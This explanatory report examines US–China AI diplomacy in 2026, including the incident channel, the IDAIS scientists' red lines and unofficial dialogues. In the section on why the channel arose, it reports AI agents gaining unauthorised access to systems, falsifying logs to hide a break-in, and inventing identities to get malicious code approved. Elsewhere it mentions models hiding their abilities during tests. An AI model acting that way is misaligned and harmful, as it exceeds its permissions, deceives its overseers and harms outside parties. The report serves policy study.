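People were involved throughout. An analyst asked the question and sent the report, officers prepared the operation, and no machine ordered anything. If American troops had boarded the ship because of a chatbot's mistake, the United States would still have complied with both the Lima statement and Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding. The human check did work in the end, which is a good argument for insisting on one, but only after several people had accepted the report without knowing where it came from. One of the sources said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. Officials familiar with the military's systems said there was no single standard for checking AI-produced information, even though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a rapid expansion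 of the use of AI in January.

There is no public sign that the United States told China about the near miss in the months before CNN reported it, and nothing in the Lima statement required it to. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the ship, a spokesperson said he was not aware of the situation, according to Huxiu. This is a stock reply and may mean only that the ministry did not want to discuss it.

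The Huxiu essay suggests that the ship led to the agreement on an incident channel, because American and Chinese negotiators met two days after CNN's story, though it acknowledges that neither government has linked the two. The timing is weak evidence, since Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold talks on AI. But the American side could have had the ship in mind all along, because its military had known about the mistake since the spring.

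### What a principle adds to a warning channel

An official who had to explain an AI acceleration to the other government could use the phrase "human control" to introduce the subject. Now that Xi has expressed the concern himself, Chinese officials would find it harder to dismiss the danger than they did at Geneva. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting is more useful here than Bessent's because it applies to AI in general, which could include AI that builds other AI.

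The phrase may also mislead, because research can speed up a great deal while people remain in charge. Both the phrase and the IDAIS scientists' red line on self-improvement without human approval suggest that the danger begins when people are no longer in charge. When Claude "leads" a task at Anthropic, a person still supervises it. A Chinese official who read that in a warning could reasonably answer that the work was under human control and there was nothing to discuss. A useful warning would need to state the speed of the research as well as the degree of human supervision, and the two governments have no agreed term for that.

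The agreements also set a precedent. Two American presidents from rival parties have now discussed human control of AI with Xi, and both administrations presented the result as an achievement. The idea outlasted the change of government that ended the Geneva talks. Bessent did not mention Lima in his reported remarks, so Trump's officials may have come up with it independently. Either way, a diplomat who wants to put an AI risk on the next summit's agenda no longer has to argue that presidents should discuss such risks.

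Neither agreement sets up a line of communication between the two governments. Neither specifies which office would receive a warning, which official would have to answer it, or what either side must report. The incident channel is the governments' first attempt to set up such a line for AI.

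## What are the AI dialogue and incident channel agreed in 2026?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold official talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. China calls the talks the AI Dialogue, and the United States calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The two governments had already held one session before their leaders announced the dialogue. They had only promised to open the incident channel, and by mid-November neither had said publicly who would answer it.

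### How AI joined the trade talks

The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) presents the result as an economic deal. The first Chinese commitments it lists concern fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chipmakers. The presidents may also have talked about AI, but the White House did not lead with it.

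AI was much more prominent at the Beijing summit of May 2026. On 14 May Bessent announced that the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He said they could have a "wholesome" dialogue because the United States was "in the lead". When China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement five days later, it mentioned a dialogue but no protocol.

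The first session took place in New York on Sunday 20 September. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent led the American side with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. The Xinhua report in China Daily has three sentences on trade, followed by one on AI. China's commerce ministry gave more detail four days later, saying that He and Bessent had held the AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultation mechanism and would follow up through the same mechanism, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) ("Commerce ministry: China and the US held a first dialogue on AI").

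Most public details of the agreement concern the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026) reported for Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that Bessent concentrated on creating it. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. The channel therefore looks like an American priority, although reporters had much better access to the American side.

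Xi arrived in Washington three days later. Before the summit, Trump had written that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and he claimed China felt the same. At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for AI development to remain under human control at all times, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

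### The two texts compared

The White House published the American text late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese text followed on 26 September and appears in full in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Each government's text on AI is three sentences long.

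| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
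| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agree to establish one for AI incidents |

The passages match almost word for word, so officials probably negotiated them together. That is an improvement on Geneva, where each government wrote its own account and used it to accuse the other.

The most visible difference is over what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the matter and seek consensus. The ministry's reply is mostly politeness, but the term could cause confusion in a real message. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable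 than any human, while Trump's officials use it for AI in general. A Chinese official who received notice of an "SI incident" might not know whether it concerned a faulty chatbot or something much more serious.

The American text says "by November" and the Chinese text says "in November", but this difference matters less. An October meeting would have satisfied only the American text. A meeting in late November satisfies the Chinese text, and also the American one if "by November" means by the end of the month.

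Both governments said only that they had agreed to establish the channel. The rest of the Chinese document suggests that the channel was not the most urgent item. AI comes seventh of eight points, after drug enforcement and before the loan of two pandas to the Atlanta zoo. In the point on trade, the two presidents endorse their negotiators' results and give instructions to carry them out, but the point on AI contains no such instruction.

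Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi then said the presidents had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and jointly prevent "the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in a post that Stan quotes that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

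### What happened in November

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He wanted the two sides to avoid misunderstandings and to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that the channel should let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models, EconoTimes reported. This suggests that each government would report on its own country's models. The words "serious" and "promptly" are the closest thing to public guidance on which incidents to report and how fast.

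Relations then became more difficult. On 16 November the Trump administration announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, and the next day Beijing threatened countermeasures. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had also resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Trump and Xi still met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese readout called for more coordination on AI safety and did not mention the chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times. The presidents discussed AI despite the new quarrel about chips, which is mildly encouraging for continuity.

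The Shenzhen meeting does not seem to have settled how the channel would work. In its report on the meeting, The Straits Times said the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" the channel, and called its scope and operation unclear. This is weaker than the September texts, though the wording is the newspaper's and not either government's.

Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) ("US–China AI dialogue gets under way") that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date for a separate session. According to the newspaper, the trade consultation mechanism was again handling the preparations, and the teams had discussed the agenda and participants in person and online. The report did not name the participants or list the topics.

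Searches of English and Chinese news found no report that the session took place, and so no details of who attended or what they discussed. The searches were not exhaustive, and the officials may have met too recently for press coverage or without announcing it. But China's commerce ministry can be quick to publicise such meetings. A new working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the ministry announced it the following day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). If weeks pass without word of the AI session, a postponement would become the more likely explanation.

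A postponement might not break a promise, because both governments promised an "exchange" in or by November without saying at what level, and the presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen.

### Why the channel came when it did

In the summer of 2026, several AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) did things that would look like an attack if a person had done them. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what VOA, citing Reuters, calls a safety exercise. They falsified logs to try to hide their activity. In August, it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater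 Cooperation On AI*.

No government ordered any of this, but an affected government might struggle to believe that. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not attacking. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him as calling a hotline "a step in the right direction" for such cases.

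The break-ins may have led to the channel, but neither government has said so. They did not lead to the dialogue itself, which Trump and Xi had agreed in May to hold, before the first break-in. The idea of a channel also predates the break-ins. According to the newsletter AI Safety China, a scholar at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) warned in May that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, and she proposed communication mechanisms for AI incidents. The break-ins probably strengthened the case for a channel by giving officials a real example of what she had described.

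Public pressure was also growing. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for stricter regulation. Both governments at first rejected restrictions on AI. Trump called the fear of extinction a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media dismissed the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as fearmongering meant to help the United States. An incident channel was easy for them to agree on because it doesn't require either country to slow down.

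American confidence probably mattered as well. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's belief in an American lead makes him feel freer to approve the talks, which fits what Bessent said in May. If the American government is willing to talk because it feels ahead, a Chinese official would find it difficult to report an acceleration in China, since that would mean telling Washington that its reason for talking might soon disappear.

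### Why finance and trade officials run it

Neither government has explained why Bessent and He Lifeng lead the AI talks. The simplest explanation is that these two senior officials were already talking regularly when the presidents wanted talks on AI. They had met for a year and a half about tariffs, rare earths and TikTok, according to TTNews (2026). On a call in late July, Bessent pressed China to keep its promises on rare earths and farm purchases, and He Lifeng complained about recent American measures.

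The main advantage of the arrangement is the seniority of the officials involved. A vice premier and a treasury secretary can take a message to their presidents much more directly than the officials who led the Geneva talks could. Bessent is also close enough to Trump that he explained the Shenzhen understanding on television the next day.

Neither man is an AI specialist, and the two governments have not published a list of the technical staff supporting them. Triolo suggested to VOA that such staff could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Without technical staff, a treasury secretary who received a message about the speed of AI research would first have to find someone to explain how serious it was.

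The same people also negotiate over tariffs and technology, which could affect how they interpret a warning. Suppose Bessent told He Lifeng in December that American AI research had doubled in speed. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so He Lifeng might suspect that Bessent was trying to show strength before the negotiations. He might also answer that China needs better chips to keep up, which would turn the conversation to export controls, as happened in Geneva. A scientist who received the same message would have fewer reasons to treat it as a bargaining move.

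The trade relationship remains unstable. Mukherjee's *How the US and China are pursuing policies* reports that in late November Washington planned new tariffs, while Beijing extended a suspension of export bans on some critical minerals but kept its power to restrict their export. He argues that each country can hurt the other badly enough to deter a complete break, but that the balance is fragile.

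The Board of Trade shows how quickly these officials can set up a new body. Trump and Xi agreed to create it in May, and it began operating in late September. It first met on 13 November, by video, and a farm working group met ten days later. The incident channel was agreed four months after the board, so at the same pace it would start operating around late January 2027. It may take longer. The consultant George Chen told The Straits Times that farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chips.

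### What the governments have left open

The September texts and Bessent's speech leave at least four basic matters undecided, or at least unpublished.

- What counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, offered AFP three candidates: a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash. These would call for different experts and different thresholds. A theft is a crime against the country reporting it, whereas an intrusion may harm the country receiving the notice.
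- Who staffs each end. Bessent and He Lifeng lead the talks, but they can hardly take calls at night. Neither government has named an office, a duty officer or a technical adviser.
- How fast a notice is due. "Promptly" doesn't specify when the clock starts, and this matters because a developer may not know what its systems have done. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack of 11–13 July. A deadline of 24 hours after the attack would have passed before OpenAI could identify the attackers, whereas a deadline of 24 hours after discovery would have allowed a week of confusion.
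- What happens afterwards. The governments have not promised to reply, hand over evidence, shut down the system responsible or hold off on retaliation while they investigate.

Triolo added that how long the channel lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information. A useful notice about a break-in would describe how the agents got in, and the other country's hackers could use the same method. If the first notice led to a leak or an attack, the second one would probably be much vaguer.

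It is also unclear how the channel relates to military communication. The two armed forces agreed at the same summit to conclude a separate memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If an AI agent got into a Chinese military network, American officials might use the AI channel, the military one or both. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders, but the governments have published no rule for passing such news to them.

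Some of this secrecy may be deliberate. If a threshold were published, companies, hackers and the other government would know exactly what they could do without triggering a notice. Officials may also have answers they have not announced. But a channel needs at least a contact address that both sides know, and there is no public sign that they have exchanged one. Several experts considered modest progress enough for November. Sam Bresnick of CSET thought the realistic aim was to begin a conversation about how each country sees the risks, and Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommended regular meetings with a narrow scope.

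### Would a research speed-up count as an incident?

AI acceleration probably would not count as an "incident" in the ordinary sense of the word, because it is gradual and nothing has gone wrong. A company whose AI speeds up its research may have been working towards that result for years. The United Daily News report describes the channel more narrowly, as one for major *sudden* incidents (重大突發事件). If Chinese officials understand the agreement that way, an acceleration over six months would not qualify.

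The categories that experts have proposed fit an AI speed-up badly too. Sisson separates deliberate attacks from accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research. The second category would cover an agent that escaped from an experiment, but not an experiment that went well and finished in half the usual time. Scholars at Tsinghua CISS suggest organising the dialogue around the three groups of risk in the International AI Safety Report: misuse, malfunction and systemic risks. A speed-up involves no misuse or malfunction. It might be a systemic risk, but the scholars think misuse by non-state actors is the most promising place to begin.

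The American proposal of September could more easily have covered an acceleration. It would have applied to AI incidents that count as national security threats, and a large enough acceleration could threaten national security without immediately harming anyone. But the proposal still required an incident, and the government with the acceleration would have decided whether its own success threatened anyone else. It could easily have concluded that it did not.

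An official could still send the warning, since no published rule forbids messages outside these definitions. But the receiving side would expect a message on this channel to be about an attack or an accident. Someone in Beijing who read that American AI research had doubled in speed might look for the harm, find none, and conclude that the Americans were hiding something. The sender would have to say at the start that nothing had gone wrong.

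The AI Dialogue is a more natural place to discuss AI acceleration. Its stated purpose, to exchange views on risks and benefits, is broad enough to include AI research automation. Its meetings could also be frequent enough. The rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research took six months, so officials meeting every two months could have discussed it while it was happening, whereas a break-in needs an answer within hours. This only works if the sessions take place, and the only confirmed one was attached to a round of trade talks.

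The dialogue's known agenda does not include AI acceleration, but Bessent's plan to compare ways of testing advanced models before release could extend to tests of how well a model does AI research. However, companies can use a model in their own research before they release it, so an acceleration could be well under way by the time the two governments compared results.

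## What have Chinese and Western scientists agreed about extreme AI risk?

In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) agreed that no AI system should be able to improve itself without human approval. This is closer to the subject of an acceleration warning than anything the US and Chinese governments have published together. IDAIS met five times between October 2023 and April 2026 and produced a joint statement each time.

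### Who runs IDAIS and who pays for it

Four computer scientists started the series. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University have both won the Turing Award, computer science's top prize. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded an AI institute at Tsinghua.

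The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, organises the meetings. It began as a project of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, and was independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). At least some of its money comes from American foundations. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists twelve-month grants for IDAIS of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Open Philanthropy, another American funder, recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513 for the Forum's work on AI policy, according to Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum — Operating Expenses*.

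A suspicious official in Beijing could therefore see IDAIS as an American project, even though Chinese scientists have belonged to the group since it began and Chinese institutions helped host two of its five meetings.

### How the scientists write a statement

The meetings last two to four days. In Beijing the scientists agreed on their text on the first day and presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. In Venice they spent the first half of the meeting on the statement before policy experts joined them, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined at that point and also signed the statement. The London participants drafted and signed theirs within three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS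 London Declaration* (2026).

The scientists publish each statement in English and Chinese, so both sides endorse the same text. They can also work much faster than diplomats, who needed more than a year to agree on one sentence about nuclear weapons. But agreement is much easier for the scientists because their statements don't bind any government.

### The five meetings

The sources for the signatories in this table are IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and, for London, Tsinghua University. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the dates of the first meeting.

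| Meeting | Dates | Partners | Signatories include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Ditchley Foundation, Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | The four founders, Geoffrey Hinton, Fu Ying |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Hinton, Fu, Robinson |
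| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Lab | The four founders, Hinton, Fu |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | The four founders |

Hinton is a Turing Award winner who also holds a Nobel Prize, and Fu is a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

At Ditchley Park, the scientists warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. They wanted governments to register the most capable models, monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits. They also called for "red lines", limits that would require a developer to shut down any system that crossed them, along with all its copies. The statement in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) does not specify the red lines.

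Five months later in Beijing, the group proposed five limits. AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves without people, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or consistently deceive people about whether they could do any of these things. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would require developers to show that their systems would stay within these limits. Countries that didn't enforce the limits would lose access to global markets for AI.

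The Venice meeting dealt mainly with how governments should prepare for emergencies. The Shanghai meeting, in July 2025, focused on deception by AI systems. At Ditchley Park the scientists had warned that future systems might escape human control, but in Shanghai they wrote that some existing systems had already shown the "capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' efforts to control them. They asked for stricter testing, red lines that outsiders could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design.

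The London statement was narrower, covering the misuse of AI by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. The signatories predicted that people with few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow more slowly. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, and called for leading AI countries to share information about AI-enabled cyber threats. Loss of control appears only in the closing paragraph. Tsinghua University reproduced the text in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society").

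Three months after London, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any malicious person directing them. The scientists had been right that serious AI hacking was close, but they had focused on malicious users. One of their proposed remedies, identity checks on users, would not have stopped agents that the developer itself was running.

### The red line on self-improvement

The Beijing signatories put self-improvement first on their list. They wanted no AI system to be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", and they included "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The second phrase is important because a model can speed up AI research without altering itself, by helping to write the code and run the experiments that produce its successor.

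The rule applies to what a system can do, whether or not it has done it, so a government could use it to warn about a worrying test result before anything had happened. But the signatories didn't specify the conditions for judging this ability. For example, a model might be able to train a successor only if someone gave it a data centre.

The phrase "approval and assistance" is also ambiguous. Suppose a company approves a project in which an AI system designs, trains and tests its own successor without further help from employees. People have approved the improvement but haven't assisted with it. The system has crossed the line if the rule requires both, but if approval is enough, a company could comply just by authorising the project. The wording favours the stricter reading, but a government defending its own company would probably prefer the looser one.

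The largest gap is that the Beijing line doesn't cover AI that helps people do research under supervision, as Claude does at Anthropic. Humans approve this work and give some assistance, so the company could have doubled its pace, as METR estimates, without crossing the line. The signatories also set no minimum amount or speed of improvement, although an acceleration warning would mainly be about speed.

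These hypothetical cases show how far the red line and the warning overlap.

| Case | Does it cross the Beijing line? | Would it justify an acceleration warning? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent copies itself to an outside server without permission, while research continues at its usual pace | Yes | No, though it may be an incident |
| AI doubles the pace of a company's research while staff supervise it | No | Yes |
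| With its developer's approval, a system builds a better successor and needs no help | Only if the rule requires assistance as well as approval | Yes |
| A test shows that a model could build a better successor alone, but its developer prevents it | Probably | Perhaps, as notice of what might follow |

The red line would therefore be a poor trigger for a government's report, because research could double in speed, or accelerate much more, without any system crossing it.

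The Venice signatories came closer to a usable definition when they proposed "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model might be about to cross a red line. A threshold for self-improvement could be the point at which AI leads half of a company's research, or at which research runs twice as fast as it would without AI. These figures are only examples, as neither the Venice nor the London statement includes specific figures. Choosing them would be hard, as METR's disagreement with Anthropic over Anthropic's own threshold suggests.

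The red line against deception also matters for a warning about AI acceleration. If a model hid its research ability during tests, the company would underestimate the acceleration, and its government would pass that underestimate on to the other government.

Official Chinese documents now contain language better suited to a warning about AI acceleration. On 14 September 2026 China released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The framework, written by TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards, lists recursive self-improvement as a risk. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the committee as writing that AI has shown "a self-accelerating trend". An American official drafting a warning could cite that phrase alongside the Beijing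 red line, because a Chinese reader would find it hard to dismiss as a foreign idea. But the framework is guidance, not law, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

### What the scientists asked governments to prepare

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice signatories asked each state to create an authority that could detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks on its territory. These authorities would then write a global contingency plan together. An international body would bring them together and make sure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures, including:

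- registration of AI models
- disclosure of information about them
- "tripwires", which are signs agreed in advance that trigger a response

Experts and the authorities would add incident reporting and keep the plans up to date. The signatories wanted all these measures regardless of when advanced AI arrived.

The proposal covers more of the warning process than a hotline would. Registration and disclosure would help a government learn what its own companies were doing, a tripwire would determine when to tell others, and a contingency plan would give the recipient steps to take. The scientists also wanted research into ways for one state to check another's claims about AI safety. If these methods extended to research speed, Beijing could check Washington's claim of an acceleration rather than take it on trust.

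Futurism's *Loss of human control or malicious use of these AI systems* criticised the statement as vague about what the risks were and how they would arise. This is a little unfair, because the signatories referred readers to the Beijing red lines. But they did not specify the tripwires, which a government would need to know exactly before it could act on them.

### Did any government take this up?

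No government appears to have adopted the whole proposal, although several have built parts of it. The closest match to the proposed international body is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which nine countries and the European Commission launched in San Francisco about ten weeks after the Venice meeting. The United States joined, but China did not. The Venice statement probably didn't lead to the network, since the founders traced it to an agreement they had made in Seoul in May 2024, four months before the scientists met.

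China later gained a counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment analysed in June 2025. Both countries now have the kind of organisation the scientists wanted to connect, but the network does not connect them.

China also registers AI models, but on a different basis. IDAIS wanted registration to depend on a model's capability or the computing power used to train it. Zhao explains that Chinese rules apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public, though regulators can then examine how the company trained the model. A company that used a powerful model only for internal research could fall outside these rules. This difference matters more for acceleration than for a faulty chatbot, because acceleration is most likely to begin with such internal models.

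The incident channel of September 2026 resembles the incident reporting that the scientists proposed, and it involves the two countries whose cooperation they most wanted. But it lacks the registration and tripwires by which a government would know when to use it. The summer's break-ins also explain its timing at least as well as the scientists' two-year-old statement does.

Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped found the IDAIS series, said in 2024 that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference when writing policy. The published remark includes no example.

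### Trust and repeated contact

IDAIS scientists met in Venice, Shanghai and London between the governments' Geneva talks and their next official session on AI. Trump's return to office and the dispute over chips did not stop them. But the scientists have never had to respond to each other during a crisis, so these meetings are good evidence only that the dialogue can continue in ordinary times.

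Many participants also know each other well. Bengio, Yao and Russell signed all of the first four statements, as did the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and two of the organisers, Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide. Fu and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, signed three. Contact continues between meetings, and in March 2026 Heide took a delegation to Tsinghua to discuss AI safety with Yao and his colleagues. Yao, Zhang and Russell also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chaired.

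This gives IDAIS a technical trust that the delegations in Geneva lacked. If Bengio told Yao that AI research really was speeding up, Yao would understand what he meant and could ask for the right evidence. He could also judge from years of experience whether Bengio was exaggerating. That trust doesn't necessarily extend to secrets. The published statements rely on general claims about AI, which scientists can agree on without revealing anything confidential.

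### Would these scientists know about an acceleration?

The gaps between IDAIS meetings have ranged from just under five months to more than ten. IDAIS met only once, in London, during the six months in which Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose sharply, and the participants discussed hackers and pathogens. Members can phone each other in between, but IDAIS has no public procedure for calling an urgent meeting.

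Few signatories work at the companies closest to automating AI research. The first four lists include one employee of a leading American AI developer, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice and Shanghai. They include nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai, advises Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese companies are slightly better represented. The head of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing, Zhipu's chief scientist signed in Venice, and a co-founder of StepFun signed in Shanghai. Most of the others work at universities and research institutes, where they would probably learn of an acceleration from public reports.

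In July 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. The IDAIS scientists had not mentioned this possibility when they met three months earlier, even though self-improvement had been first on their list of red lines since 2024. They may have known less than the companies' staff, or the omission may have been tactical, since both governments fear terrorists and could more easily agree to act against them than to limit their own research.

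Confidentiality would limit what even a participant with inside knowledge could say. Bowman could know exactly how much Claude speeds up research at Anthropic and still be unable to tell Yao anything the company hadn't published, and a researcher at Zhipu would be in the same position. IDAIS would be more useful after an official warning, when its members could explain what the figures meant and whether they were plausible.

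### Are the signatories representative?

IDAIS can also be criticised because its members selected themselves. The organisers want to reduce extreme risks from AI, so they naturally invite people who believe in those risks, and people who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to attend or sign a statement about it. The statements therefore show that some eminent Chinese and Western scientists agree, but not how many of their colleagues do.

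There is evidence that Chinese decision-makers see the matter differently. Kyle Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese AI companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but they have less computing power and believe a runaway acceleration is still far off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree. Xi has spoken publicly of AI "loss of control", but a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* doubted that he meant what safety researchers mean by it.

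The concern extends beyond the IDAIS membership. Zheng Nanning briefed China's Politburo on AI in April 2025, and at a conference in Shanghai that July he warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. He signed none of the first four IDAIS statements. One prominent expert's warning doesn't establish what most Chinese scientists think, but it suggests that the idea isn't limited to people invited by an American non-profit.

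The organisers don't seem to have answered the objection directly, but Heide's earlier work implies a reply. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) describes such meetings as a promising way to reduce large-scale risks and aims to make them more effective. A meeting with that purpose needs influential people who are willing to work on the problem, and a representative sample would be of little use. This is a reasonable defence of the guest list but a weaker one of the publicity, since the IDAIS website has a headline about what "Western and Chinese scientists" think, without any qualification.

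The selection helps an acceleration warning because a recipient who already takes self-improvement seriously won't dismiss the message as academic, as Chinese officials reportedly did in Geneva. But if Yao took the warning to a minister who thought runaway acceleration was decades away, the minister might discount it because Yao had been worried since 2023.

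## Do unofficial dialogues reach the people who decide?

IDAIS is one of several unofficial forums in which Chinese and American experts discuss AI. Most of the others have fewer famous scientists and more former diplomats, generals and defence officials, who should find it easier to reach a government. These forums do seem to reach governments, but mainly with proposals that officials can study for months, and none of the successes that participants claim involved urgent news.

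### Brookings and Tsinghua

The longest-running of these dialogues began in October 2019 between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and CISS, Tsinghua University's security centre. CISS deputy director Xiao Qian recalls in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that Brookings proposed it to a former Chinese vice foreign minister at a forum that July. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded it, and the teams usually meet in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

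The teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026, about one every six months (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, 2026). The twelfth took place in Munich in February 2025 (Tsinghua CISS, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)*, 2025), so at least three rounds fell in the 28 months when the governments held no AI talks. Xiao says each new set of sanctions makes the meetings harder, but none has stopped them.

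Colin Kahl, who was leading the American team in January 2025, had been Biden's under secretary of defense for policy. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies. Xiao's centre draws on more than 20 Chinese experts, though they don't all attend every round.

For the first few years the teams published nothing, which Meserole thinks helped them build trust. They exchanged memos before the early meetings, and he found the ones about how AI systems fail most useful. The memos made it harder for each side to believe that the other didn't understand the dangers, a belief that would give both a reason to cut corners on safety.

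The teams also play war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution writes scenarios in which an AI-enabled system makes a mistake, without saying which country the system belongs to. In some games, Chinese and American players have played on the same team and tried to prevent the mistake from starting a war.

The experts' main published product is a pair of glossaries, one American and one Chinese. Each side gives its own definitions and doesn't have to accept the other's. Brookings (2024) released the American glossary in August 2024 and has added to it twice. The American glossary defines loss of control as people being unable to direct or oversee an AI system, and lists self-improvement as a possible cause. The experts have therefore touched on AI research automation, but they have no agreed term for the speed of research.

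### The other dialogues

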